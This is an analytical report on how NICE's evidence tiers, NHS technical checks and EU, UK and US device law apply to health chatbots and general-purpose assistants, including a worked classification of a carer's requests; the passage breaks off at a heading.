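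Wysa's chatbot also collects symptoms and questionnaire scores for NHS Talking Therapies. It flags people whose answers a professional should review and offers mindfulness exercises during the referral. According to NICE, a service pays £10,180 for setup and then between £1.39 and £3.90 per referral. Both chatbots would probably belong in the ESF's "drive" group, because they use individual health information for triage. Yet Wysa's product is in Class I and Limbic Access is in Class IIa, so products with similar functions can be in different device classes.

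NICE had much more evidence for Limbic than for Wysa. Its *Committee discussion* lists two large peer-reviewed British studies of Limbic, a validation study, the company's own evaluations and a survey of practitioners. For Wysa, the committee had three responses to NICE's requests for information, but no comparative data or published research. Wysa would probably have failed standard 14, which requires at least one high-quality study for this group. The early assessment still allowed both products to be used, partly because the risk was low. Early economic results also suggested that a chatbot could be worth its price if it saved just a few minutes per assessment.

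As conditions of the three-year permission, both products need approval under the NHS's technical checklist, and the companies must confirm that they have agreements to collect the evidence. The companies must also contact NICE every year and submit their results at the end. The main questions are whether the chatbots collect good information, whether that information affects clinical decisions, how much time the chatbots save and what patients think of them. The NHS pays for the chatbots from its ordinary budget, and the companies arrange funding for the research.

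NICE, as evaluator, and NHS England, as buyer, disagreed about what to measure. According to NICE's *Draft Guidance Themed Comments*, NHS England called the draft guidance "disappointing" because it did not assess the issues that concerned it most, and warned of a discussion about whether the NHS would recognise the guidance at all. The objection appears in the published list of comments under outcomes for clinical assessment.

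NICE could keep the evaluation manageable by leaving out diagnosis, treatment and remote monitoring, because a clinician still carries out the full assessment. The chatbot would therefore affect patients mostly through a professional's decisions.

### Studies of the framework in use

Research on ordinary health apps suggests that the tiers are harder to apply than they appear. *Application of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Evidence Standards* (Forsyth, Chase and colleagues, 2021) compared the 2019 version of the ESF with the published evidence on 39 technologies for managing type 2 diabetes. About half were text-message services and most of the rest were mobile apps. All 39 fell into the highest tier, which at the time had two levels: 3a for preventing and managing disease, and 3b for treatment, diagnosis and active monitoring.

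Eleven technologies met the "best practice" standard, three met the minimum and 25 met neither. These figures are from the paper's results and are supported by its list of individual products, but its abstract gives 13, three and 23. By either set of figures, over half of the technologies met neither standard, even though 36 of the 59 underlying studies were randomised trials.

The failure rate is probably less serious than it looks. Twelve of the 25 technologies that fell short did so only because the researchers had not given a statistical reason for their sample size. That is a weakness, because a small trial can miss a useful effect or exaggerate one, but it does not show that the product is useless. Other technologies had more basic problems, such as no comparison group or no statistical testing. Forsyth and colleagues also had to decide what NICE meant by "high quality data", and more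 products would have passed under a more lenient reading.

The same review found that an app encouraging exercise and a better diet could fall into tier 2 for people without diabetes, as a healthy living product, and tier 3 for people with diabetes, as a way to manage their disease. The 2022 revision partly removes this problem by placing personalised lifestyle guidance in tier C whether or not the user is ill. But assessors now have to decide what counts as personalised. It is unclear, for example, whether a calorie target that an app calculates from age and weight would count.

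Forsyth and colleagues also objected that the tiers did not always follow risk. Automatically sending data to a professional moved a product to the top level, although this did not obviously make it more dangerous. Their main example is confusing, because they say a pill reminder and a more complex coaching app are in the same level, but their own table puts the coaching app in the higher one. The data-sharing objection still applies to the 2022 text, in which a diary that automatically shares its entries to inform care moves from tier B to tier C. There is a case for NICE's approach, because a clinician may act on wrong data, but a professional who sees the data may also notice a problem that the patient has missed.

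An earlier study by Nwe and colleagues, cited by Forsyth and colleagues, tested whether two researchers would put the same app in the same tier. The researchers classified 76 apps from the NHS app library and disagreed on 34 (45%). Both were specialists in mobile health, whereas NHS England had wanted a framework that commissioners could use without such expertise. NICE has since revised the tiers, so agreement may have improved, but assessors still have to make many similar judgements.

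More recently, *Evolving Digital Health Technologies* (Bahadori, Buckle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the ESF is too static for AI and relies too heavily on conventional trials and too little on real-world evidence. Its example is KardiaMobile, a portable heart monitor whose AI, according to the paper, needs continual updates. The paper proposes evaluating products in stages, testing them under supervision in real services and updating the framework as evidence arrives. It is a viewpoint article based on literature and professional experience, and it presents no new data.

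The criticism is only partly fair to the 2022 text. Bahadori and colleagues list four components of the ESF, which do not match its five families of standards, and they give little weight to the standards on real-world evidence and changing performance. They also discuss the voluntary ESF as though it were a regulatory approval process. Their criticism of the cost is stronger, since a small company may struggle to pay for the necessary studies. A buyer also cannot tell from an agreement to monitor a changing product when the original evidence has become too old.

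Others regard the ESF as a model for AI regulation. *Aligning vision and reality*, Health Innovation Network's commentary on the evidence that the national AI commission received, describes it as a strong foundation for sorting innovations and matching them with proportionate evidence. The two positions are compatible because a sensible system of categories can still need better rules for products that change.

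### The NHS checklist, Germany and France

A company that wants to sell to the NHS usually meets a second set of requirements, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC). NHS England simplified these technical checks in February 2026. The supplier completes a form, which the buyer reviews during procurement. The law does not require the DTAC, but NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* describes it as essential for companies that want the NHS and social care to use their products.

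DTAC covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security and interoperability (the ability to exchange data with other systems). The user guide to the ESF describes these as pass-or-fail categories, with a separate score for usability and accessibility. A company must supply this evidence before the sale, but it does not have to show that patients get better or that the product is worth its price.

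The new form replaced the old one on 6 April 2026 and has 25% fewer questions, according to NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*. NHS England removed questions that duplicated other processes, including device regulation. It also stopped requiring a company's named clinical safety officer to take NHS Digital's training course, HTN reports. More changes are likely because NHS England is still reviewing the two clinical risk standards for makers and users of health software.

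Germany and France link evidence to payment much more directly. *International practices in health technology assessment and public financing* (Mezei, Horváth and colleagues, 2023) compared their systems with those of Britain, Belgium and Finland as of mid-2023. Germany's scheme covers digital health applications (DiGA). To qualify, an app or web platform must be for patients, carry the European CE mark and be a Class I or IIa medical device. The maker must meet requirements such as data protection, security and ease of use, and show a positive effect on care, which can be either a medical benefit or an improvement in the structure and processes of care that matters to patients. Health insurers then have to pay for the product.

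The French system covers connected medical devices that patients use themselves or have implanted, as well as telemonitoring, in which professionals follow a patient's condition from a distance. The device must have a CE mark and a medical purpose. The company must apply for reimbursement, supply clinical evidence of the device's actual benefit and added value, and meet standards for security and data exchange. In Germany, an improvement in the organisation of care can count as a benefit, whereas the French criteria that Mezei and colleagues list emphasise clinical benefit.

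In both Germany and France, a product must be a medical device before its maker can seek payment through these schemes. The ESF also covers wellness apps and administrative software, but NICE notes that it isn't linked to any reimbursement scheme and that the UK has no central scheme for digital products. A company that meets all 21 standards still has to persuade local buyers. The German and French schemes give companies a better reason to produce evidence, but they exclude products whose makers avoid claiming a medical purpose.

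Payment schemes do not guarantee large markets either. Mezei and colleagues cite figures showing that DiGA revenue made up only 0.01% of German healthcare spending. A firm with a large consumer business might not think such a market worth the cost of a trial.

### Whether the 2022 text still applies

The August 2022 version of the ESF is still current. In July 2026, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Understanding the evidence for a technology before adopting it*, the official guidance for NHS and care organisations, still told buyers to determine a product's evidence tier and then review the appropriate standards. It also recommended the reduced set of 16 standards for products without a full evidence base. NICE's *Digital health*, a page for developers and buyers, also recommends the framework.

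Parts of the ESF are nevertheless out of date. NICE intended to review the framework every year, starting in 2023, but Standard 1 still gives June 2023 as the end date for accepting CE marking. Buyers can still use the tiers, but they will need to check current regulatory requirements elsewhere.

NICE expects to publish a version of the ESF for social care in spring 2027. The current ESF is meant for both health and social care, but it was "designed for healthcare" and does not fully reflect adult social care, according to NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital care technologies*. The new version will have to address outcomes such as independence, dignity and control over one's life, and draw on practical experience as well as research. Relevant products include care planning systems, falls sensors, digital medication systems and tools for managing staff. NICE will not use the framework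 to approve individual products.

The government commissioned this work because care providers often have little reliable evidence to go on. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Developing evidence standards for digital technologies in adult social care* (2026) reports that much of the existing evidence comes from suppliers and that evaluators measure outcomes inconsistently. Buyers often rely on demonstrations, recommendations from colleagues and local word of mouth.

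DTAC is also difficult to apply in this sector because some care organisations lack specialist staff or digital infrastructure. Councils and local NHS bodies should still use it when they buy technology for social care, according to NHS England's *Other regulatory and assurance processes*. The Department of Health and Social Care is still exploring how to assure technology that care providers or members of the public buy themselves.

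## Legal analysis of intended purpose and unintended use

Device regulators also start from a product's intended purpose, which the company largely decides. In Britain and the EU, a general-purpose assistant with no medical marketing can probably stay outside device law, whatever people ask it. ChatGPT Health is a harder case because OpenAI built and advertised it for health questions. When OpenAI launched it in January 2026, the company stated that it was not for diagnosis or treatment, but some legal writers consider it a medical device despite the disclaimer.

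### How software becomes a medical device

Under the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states. Medical purposes include diagnosing, treating, preventing and predicting disease. If two companies sold the same language model and only one advertised it for spotting skin cancer, only that company would be selling a medical device.

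This rule makes sense because a company controls what it claims about a product but not how customers use it. Some people with diabetes weigh their food on kitchen scales, for example, but it would be unreasonable to make every manufacturer of kitchen scales run a clinical study. The rule's weakness is that a company can expect heavy medical use and profit from it without stating a medical purpose.

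The EU follows the same principle. Its Medical Device Regulation defines the intended purpose as the use the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and in the clinical evaluation. Manufacturers make the assessment themselves, and it nearly always depends on the individual case, according to *Software*, a page by the Finnish regulator Fimea.

To help them, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member states' representatives, publishes guidance. It last revised the text on 17 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. In the MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), the decision has five steps:

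1. Check that the product is software, meaning instructions that turn input data into output data.
2. Check whether it is an accessory to a medical device or merely controls one, in which case separate rules apply.
3. Check that it does more than store, send, compress or simply search for data.
4. Check that it acts for the benefit of individual patients. Medical literature, population statistics and generic treatment pathways do not count.
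5. Check that it meets the definition of medical device software, which requires a medical purpose.

A general-purpose assistant easily passes the first three steps because it is software, does not control a device, and writes new text rather than retrieving records. Whether it passes the fourth depends on the conversation. An explanation of how sleeping tablets work resembles medical literature, but advice on whether a particular woman with dementia can take another tablet tonight is for an individual's benefit. The maker's statement matters at the fifth step, because an assistant that passes the other four is still not a medical device if its maker intends no medical purpose.

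Under the MDCG's guidance, a simple search function is not a device, but a search that uses language processing may be one if it contributes to a medical purpose. An assistant's maker therefore could not rely on the comparison with a library catalogue if it had advertised the assistant for diagnosis. Without such advertising, language processing alone would not make the assistant a device.

The MDCG also states that the risk of harm is not a criterion for qualification, so risk matters only after a product qualifies as a device. The ESF differs because its tiers reflect potential harm. Device law would cover a harmless program with a stated medical purpose, but might not cover an assistant that gives dangerous advice to millions of people.

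An assistant that qualified as a medical device could face strict requirements. The EU puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa by default. The software moves to Class IIb if a decision based on wrong information could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Where several rules fit, the strictest applies. People may ask the same assistant about a sore throat or a possible stroke, so an assistant whose maker claimed a broad medical purpose could end up in Class III. The maker would also need clinical evidence for its medical claims, which gives it a strong reason to avoid making them.

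### The American exclusions

Under US law too, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing disease or other conditions, for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. In 2016, Congress removed five kinds of software function from this definition: administration, healthy living, patient records, the transfer and display of data, and some support for clinical decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, applies these exclusions to each function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions.

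A function must meet four conditions to qualify for the decision support exclusion. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines. It must give recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional review the basis for them. An assistant that advises the public fails the third condition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device.

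Oddly, the FDA's position on the same software can depend on who receives its output. One FDA example is software that drafts a treatment plan, including possible medicines, for a person with cognitive impairment. If a health professional reviews and finalises the plan, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. If the software instead gave the plan to a man caring for his mother at home, it would meet the definition of a device.

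The difference exists because a professional can check the advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they have little time to consider anything else. A tired carer at two in the morning probably has less time than a doctor in a clinic, and has less training.

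The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version three weeks old. Critics of an earlier version, from 2022, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed conditions without a basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The current text has an exclusion for some professional tools that offer only one recommendation, provided it is the only clinically appropriate one, but no equivalent exclusion for tools that advise patients.

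A company can still argue that it intends its assistant to provide general information and not recommendations, even though the FDA's sentence about patients and caregivers, read alone, seems to cover any assistant that gives medical advice. The FDA was interpreting a provision about what software is "intended" to do. It also keeps its existing enforcement policies for patient tools, under which it chooses not to enforce requirements for some low-risk devices. Its guidance states the agency's current thinking and does not bind a court.

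The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), dated 6 January, sets out one of those policies. The agency does not intend to examine whether a product is a device if the product is only for general wellness and presents a low risk. Such a product can help people relax, sleep or exercise, and its maker can claim that healthy habits may help them live well with a condition such as type 2 diabetes. A claim to treat an anxiety disorder would take the product outside the policy.

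A chatbot easily passes most of the FDA's risk test because the test mainly covers physical hazards. The agency asks whether a product pierces the skin, is an implant or uses a technology, such as a laser, that needs specific controls. Its examples of products that are not low risk include sunlamps and brain stimulators, but none of them is software that gives bad advice.

The limit to general wellness is much harder for an assistant to meet. In a passage on products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, the FDA excludes any product whose advertising, interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or gives guidance on treatment. A qualifying product may suggest that a professional's opinion could help, but only without naming a disease. The FDA probably wrote the passage with watches and other wearables in mind, since elsewhere it allows some claims that mention diseases.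 Even so, an assistant that discusses a possible urine infection and the dose of a sedative does more than encourage a healthy lifestyle.

An assistant outside the wellness policy loses the FDA's assurance that the agency will not examine whether it is a device, but it does not automatically become one. The company can argue that the product does not meet the definition, and the FDA can still choose not to act.

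### Is ChatGPT Health a device?

In its launch announcement, OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as "designed to support, not replace, medical care". Users could connect their medical records and wellness apps, then ask for help with test results, doctors' appointments, diet, exercise or choosing insurance. OpenAI's fine print also disclaims use for the diagnosis or treatment of "any health condition", according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions*.

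The legal problem differs among these uses. Help with insurance is mostly administrative, and ordinary advice on exercise probably counts as wellness. Explaining test results is much closer to diagnosis. If a user uploads a blood test and the assistant says that a low iron level and recent tiredness could indicate anaemia, it has used personal medical data to suggest a condition.

Quincy Martin, a student fellow at the Petrie-Flom Center, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, argue in the centre's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that US law already covers the product. One function with a medical purpose is enough to bring a product within the FDA's reach. To determine that purpose, the agency can look beyond the company's claims to the product's design, the circumstances of its distribution and the company's knowledge of actual use. OpenAI knows that people routinely ask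 ChatGPT about their health. If it has not built in restrictions to stop people seeking a diagnosis, Martin and Peile regard that omission as a deliberate design choice and therefore as evidence of intent.

The last step is the weakest. A company may leave out a restriction because it wants people to use the product for diagnosis, or because the restriction would block harmless questions or work unreliably. Martin and Peile also do not test how ChatGPT Health responds to someone who asks for a diagnosis. They point to the lack of safeguards in its advertisements, which is poor evidence of what the product does.

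OpenAI's own marketing may be better evidence for their conclusion. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?* reports that the marketing showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms. Alleviating disease is a medical purpose in the EU definition, and mitigating it is one in the American definition. OpenAI has also publicised the story of the woman whose mother went to hospital after ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke. A regulator could reasonably ask why OpenAI would promote this result if it did not intend people to use ChatGPT that way. However, relieving a symptom is not always treating a disease, and a customer's story is weaker evidence than a direct claim.

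Nordberg, Holmberg and de Heer (2026), legal scholars at Lund University, go further in *When AI Becomes a Health Advisor*. They write that ChatGPT Health "plainly" meets the EU definition of a medical device and that the disclaimer appears designed to avoid this result. "Plainly" seems too strong. They do not work through the definition, and the MDCG ties it to the manufacturer's intended purpose, so a regulator would have to give the disclaimer some weight. But the regulator would also have to consider the promotional material and the use of personal medical records, which both support their conclusion.

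Nordberg and colleagues explain that if ChatGPT Health were a medical device, it could also count as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, with strict requirements on data quality and bias. Without device status, the rules for general-purpose models would probably still apply, and users would still have to be told they were dealing with an AI system, but neither requirement would make OpenAI show that patients benefit.

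OpenAI excluded users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area from the first trial, probably because of privacy, device and AI rules, Nordberg and colleagues think. At launch, the practical legal question for the man looking after his mother in England was therefore about the ordinary assistant on his phone.

### The case against device status

The best argument against classifying an ordinary assistant as a medical device is that it is a general-purpose tool. The MDCG excludes software intended only for non-medical purposes, such as word processing, email and messaging, even though doctors and patients use all of these to discuss illness. A person can ask an assistant about a rash, a tax return or a recipe. If medical questions alone made it a medical device, search engines and online forums could also qualify, and companies might block health topics altogether.

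A second defence rests on the freedom to give and receive information. A medical textbook is not a medical device, even if a reader uses it for self-diagnosis. An assistant that explains the same facts in simpler language arguably does the same thing as a good textbook. Regulators would need a convincing reason to require approval for the assistant's explanation when the textbook can be sold without it.

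Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, presented ChatGPT Health as a response to problems with access to care and continuity of care, according to Entrepreneur. Nordberg and colleagues accept that such tools could make it easier to seek health information, and the FDA supports wider access to safe and effective decision support for patients. Without an assistant, people who avoid contacting their GP may get no advice at all.

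These arguments are stronger for an ordinary assistant than for ChatGPT Health. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Health a medical name, connected it to medical records and advertised it for health questions, so it is difficult to compare with a word processor. The textbook comparison is also weaker when an answer depends on one person's blood test, because the MDCG distinguishes generic information from actions that benefit an individual patient. Access is mainly a reason for regulators to be lenient, since a cheap scanner that reached people without a nearby hospital would still be a medical device.

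In the United States, some legal experts have also raised concerns about how far the FDA's authority extends over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. As a model becomes better at medicine, it more closely resembles a practitioner, and device law was not written to license practitioners.

ChatGPT Health's explanation of personal test results probably meets the definition of a device in all three legal systems, at least when it relates a result to a possible disease. The case is weaker for its advice on diet and weaker still for its advice on insurance. OpenAI could reasonably contest any of these conclusions, using the disclaimer as its main evidence.

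The boundary between the two products has since become less clear. By July 2026, OpenAI was letting US users draw on their connected records anywhere in ChatGPT. The FDA could in principle regulate one function without regulating the rest. The MDCG gives a comparable example of a voice recorder with added software that detects dementia, where the software is a device but the recorder is not. But the recorder would still work without that software, whereas an assistant uses the same model to explain a blood test and plan a meal. A regulator would therefore have trouble separating the part to regulate from the rest.

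### Claims, functions and foreseeable use

A disclaimer like OpenAI's makes medical use unintended, at least on paper. It is hard to decide when such use has become so common, or so well supported by the product, that a regulator should stop treating it as unintended. A regulator could judge purpose by the maker's claims, the product's functions or the use the maker can foresee. The table shows the likely result of relying on each of these alone.

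| Product | Maker's claims | Product's functions | Foreseeable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search engine | Not a device | Probably not a device if it only retrieves pages | Device |
| General-purpose assistant | Not a device | Device in some conversations | Device |
| ChatGPT Health | Disputed | Probably a device when it interprets test results | Device |
| Limbic Access | Device | Device | Device |

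Claims are the easiest to check, and a company can know its legal position in advance. They include advertisements and product names as well as the disclaimer. But a company can remove every medical phrase from its marketing without changing any of the assistant's answers. If the public already knows that the assistant answers health questions, the company may lose very little by leaving this out of its marketing.

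A product's functions are harder to disguise than its intended purpose. Anyone can ask an assistant about chest pain and read the answer, and experiments have examined how often language models produce device-like advice. The FDA already considers functionality in its wellness policy. But a general-purpose model can do almost anything with text, so a strict test of its capabilities would classify the whole assistant as a device. Testing individual answers instead could give different results for the same question on different days.

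A test based on foreseeable use comes closest to addressing the public health concern. OpenAI has counted hundreds of millions of people who ask about health each week, so it can foresee this use. However, a test of foreseeability alone would also classify search engines as medical devices. It would also conflict with the concept of off-label use, which assumes that a manufacturer can foresee a use without intending it. Regulators normally expect device manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse, but that duty arises only after a product has qualified as a device.

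NICE's ESF partly accounts for foreseeable use, because its definition of intended purpose also covers how people are generally likely to use a technology. This could let an assessor evaluate an assistant that falls outside a device regulator's remit. However, "generally" is hard to apply here. Health accounts for a small share of ChatGPT's messages, but a much larger share of its users ask about health each week. Counting users seems more sensible than counting messages, because a product can be important to someone's health even if they mostly use it to write emails.

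No single test works well for assistants. A reasonable combination would start with the maker's claims, including its marketing, and add any functions it built for health, such as a connection to medical records. Foreseeable use could then help decide disputed cases. This approach would probably cover ChatGPT Health but not a search engine. An ordinary assistant would be close to the line, and current UK and EU law would probably exclude it.

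### The Airlock workshop

The MHRA examined the same problem at a workshop on 5 February 2026. The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme that explores regulatory questions with real products. Participants came from the MHRA, NICE, NHS England, industry, clinical practice and universities, and included patient representatives and specialists in AI and ethics. The PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, helped run the workshop and led the drafting of its report. The MHRA published the report with a statement that it is not agency policy, so the delegates' views have no legal force.

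Numan, a digital healthcare provider, was one of the two companies taking part. Its health coach, Nu, runs on a language model, and Numan currently presents it as a wellness tool rather than a medical device. A second system, Aegis, supports and monitors the conversations. Numan wanted to add personalised explanations of blood test results and needed to know whether this would make Nu a medical device.

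Delegates thought the use of personal medical data would be a key factor. Nu would approach the boundary if it interpreted someone's blood test to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or if Numan claimed that it could. OpenAI offers a similar function in ChatGPT Health. Numan raised the question with a regulator before adding the feature, while OpenAI launched its product with a disclaimer, initially outside Britain.

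The other company, TORTUS, has a tool that drafts clinical notes. Delegates discussed when help with documentation becomes help with a clinical decision, which would probably move the tool out of Class I. A summary can affect care even if it contains no advice, because an error about an allergy is much more dangerous than most mistakes in a note. Links to electronic health records could make such errors more serious. Delegates also expected clinicians to check the notes less carefully as they came to trust them, which would weaken the main safeguard. The MHRA has since published guidance on classifying voice technology, according to GMJ News' *UK Regulator Clarifies Classification Rules for Voice-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

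Delegates looked for wording that would separate medical from non-medical software. Verbs such as "diagnose", "assess" and "screen" tend to imply a medical purpose, as do outputs that recommend a change of dose. But delegates accepted that single words are not enough. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, yet they felt it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. They also warned companies against names such as "Clinical Companion" for tools with no clinical purpose.

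The delegates' most debatable suggestion was that the wording of an answer affects whether it counts as medical advice. They regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice if the information was new, and thought that a model that gave such answers was likely to qualify as a device. They did not regard "You may have this disease" as medical advice, because it leaves the decision to the user.

This is hard to reconcile with the existing approach to "direct diagnosis", a term used in classifying devices. The MHRA explains in the same document that an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since the delegates were discussing whether a product is a device and the existing approach applies to products that already are. Still, it would be strange if a tentative diagnosis could affect a device's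 class but could not help qualify a product as a device.

The word "may" is also a poor guide to harm. "You may be having a stroke" should send someone to hospital, while "You have a cold" will rarely change what they do. If the assistant tells the man that his mother may have an infection, he is likely to act on it, and he has no professional with him to judge how likely it is. A developer could train a model to add "may" to every diagnosis, which would change the model's legal position without making its advice safer.

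Delegates were more convincing about disclaimers. They thought that a line such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was not enough when the product gave definite diagnoses, and that actual functions and risks should ultimately decide whether it was a device. This would change the present law considerably, so their view is better read as an argument for reform. UK law relies on the manufacturer's intended purpose, and in the EU the MDCG explicitly excludes risk of harm from the decision.

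A disclaimer can still be useful if the product's behaviour matches it. Delegates suggested that companies limit answers to predefined uses, disable diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools and direct users to professional help when a question suggests high risk. Such restrictions would be better evidence of a non-medical purpose than a disclaimer alone. Delegates also proposed that companies publish explanations of why their products are not devices, although the MHRA could not enforce this.

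### The displacement problem

Restrictions create a commercial problem for the companies that adopt them. Suppose Numan stops Nu from discussing possible diagnoses because it has not tested Nu for that purpose. A user who wants to know what an abnormal blood result means can paste it into a general-purpose assistant and get an answer within seconds. Numan loses the user's attention, and the user moves from a product with a limited, monitored purpose to one without those limits.

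Regulation could therefore make people less safe if it applied only to companies that admit to a medical purpose, and so could evidence tiers. A company that declared its product to be in tier C would have to pay for a study, while a competitor with a broader product and no declared purpose would not. Some companies might then avoid medical claims or drop useful medical features, and the best-tested products might not be the most widely used.

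Delegates were concerned that users would leave a restricted tool, but the workshop produced no figures on how many would. Many plausibly would, since general-purpose assistants are already on people's phones and answer questions on any subject. The Health Foundation found greater trust in NHS-provided AI, so some users might prefer a regulated product if they knew the difference, but the trust people report in a survey does not always determine which app they use.

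The delegates proposed that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice, so that people would rely on regulated sources. This would remove the unfair advantage but have serious drawbacks. Someone would have to define medical advice, which the delegates had found difficult even for a recommendation to walk. A broad definition could block an explanation of how metformin works, while careful phrasing could get around a narrow one. The proposal would also leave people without an answer when no regulated tool or professional was available. Numan and other providers of health products would gain from it commercially, which is a reason to examine it carefully but not to dismiss it.

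Device law also gives the MHRA no obvious way to impose such a rule on a product that is not a device. Delegates suggested that health services and clinicians could act as "smoke detectors" for use outside a product's purpose, since lay users may not notice it. That might work for a tool a clinic has recommended. But a GP is much less likely to detect a problem with an assistant the patient has never mentioned, and a maker outside device law has no surveillance duty to look for one.

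British and American officials have discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA has also received hundreds of comments on how to approach the technology in medical devices. Rules for generative AI in medical devices would help companies such as Numan, but they would not apply to a general-purpose assistant unless regulators also changed how they decide what counts as a device.

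## Applying the NICE tiers to a general-purpose assistant

The ESF covers many products that are not medical devices, so an assessor could try to classify an assistant even if device law does not apply to it. The desk test below is an original analysis that matches each of five requests from an invented carer to the tier that seems closest in NICE's text. NICE has not approved these classifications, and another assessor could reasonably choose differently.

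The carer looks after her 79-year-old father, who has type 2 diabetes and takes gliclazide, a tablet that lowers blood glucose and sometimes lowers it too far. She uses one assistant on her phone to draft a letter asking the council for a care assessment, to explain gliclazide and to plan his meals. One evening he is confused and his glucose reading is low, and she asks it whether he needs an ambulance. She also talks to the assistant every night about how lonely she has become.

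### The five requests

| Request | Closest tier and group | Other plausible readings | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the council | B: communicating about health and care | A, or out of scope | Whether writing a message counts as communicating |
| Explanation of gliclazide | B: promoting good health | C: drive | Whether the answer concerns the medicine or her father |
| Meal plan | C: inform | C: treat | Whether his diet is healthy living or treatment |
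| Low reading with confusion | C: treat | C: drive or diagnose | Which part of the answer the assessor classifies |
| Evening talks about loneliness | C: inform | B: promoting good health, or C: treat | How unwell the carer is |

The letter seems the least risky request, but no group fits it well. Tier A is for products that save money or staff time, and the letter saves only the carer's time. The communicating group is for products that carry messages in both directions, but the assistant only writes one letter for her to send. Tier B seems closer than tier A because the letter should help her arrange her father's care. An assessor could also rule the request out of scope, since a letter to a council has no clear medical, wellness or efficiency purpose. If a council officer used the same assistant to draft the reply, that use would save staff time and belong in tier A.

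*Medical Mobile App Classification* (Nwe, Larsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which two specialists used an earlier version of the ESF to classify apps from the NHS library. They disagreed about MyChoicePad, an app that helps people communicate through symbols and signs. One called it a communication app, although it carries no messages, and the other called it a system service, although it was unclear what system it made more efficient.

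For the letter, the choice between tiers A and B changes only three standards. Neither tier requires evidence of effectiveness, but a poor letter could do some harm. If it leaves out the father's low readings at night, the council may underestimate how much help he needs.

A general explanation of gliclazide belongs in tier B, where NICE also puts an app with information and self-care advice for lymphoedema, a condition that causes swelling. But the carer may add that her father has kidney disease and hardly ate today. An answer that takes account of these facts is specific to him, and NICE lists support for the safe and effective use of medicines as a way of driving clinical management. The two facts would therefore move the request from tier B to the "drive" group, for which a company needs at least one high-quality study. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could add these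 facts without the carer typing them.

The meal plan is personalised, which puts it in tier C. The "inform" group covers personalised guidance on healthy living but excludes treatment for a diagnosed condition, and diet is part of how people control type 2 diabetes. NICE's examples could support placing the plan in either the "inform" or the "treat" group. The user guide puts a diabetes app with tracking and diary options in the "inform" group, and a self-management app for chronic lung disease, which includes a rehabilitation programme, in the "treat" group. A plan intended to lower the father's glucose seems closer to the lung disease app. If it belongs in the "treat" group, the company would need a study that tried the plan on people, whereas an evaluation of ordinary use might be enough for the "inform" group. The meal plan also affects the safety of the medicine, since a sharp cut in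 carbohydrates could contribute to a low glucose reading while he takes gliclazide.

A useful answer to the ambulance question would explain that low glucose can cause confusion, which is close to diagnosis. It would also tell her to give him something sugary if he can swallow safely, which is treatment, and explain when to call 999, which is triage. The ESF has a different group for each, and urgent triage fits the "drive" group badly. Since the highest group applies, "treat" is the safest choice.

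Device guidance creates an incentive to leave out treatment advice. Under the MHRA's *Appendix 1 symptom checkers*, software that only directs people to suitable care, such as a GP or A&E, is unlikely to be a device, while software that recommends treatment, such as first aid, may be one. An assistant that said only "call 999" would be more likely to stay outside device law than one that also recommended sugar, even though the advice about sugar could matter more in the minutes before an ambulance arrives.

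The evening talks have no obvious place in the ESF. The communicating group covers contact with other people, and the group for promoting good health covers information that is not personalised. "Inform" is closest because it includes personalised guidance on good health, although someone who wants company may not want guidance.

The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* helps with part of the problem by setting two tests for whether software is a medical device, medical purpose and functionality. An AI companion that replies to a user's messages easily passes the functionality test, so its status depends on its purpose. A product for poor sleep has no medical purpose if its maker limits it to sleep problems below clinical levels, but has one if the poor sleep may be part of insomnia disorder or depression. By the same reasoning, talking about ordinary loneliness is probably a wellbeing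 use, and helping someone with persistent low mood may be a medical one. The carer could move from the first use to the second over a few weeks without changing what she does each evening. The right tier would then depend on how ill she is, which she may not know.

Nwe and colleagues found this problem in ordinary apps too. The same mindfulness exercises could count as self-management for someone with anxious feelings and as treatment for someone with an anxiety disorder.

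### Would two assessors agree?

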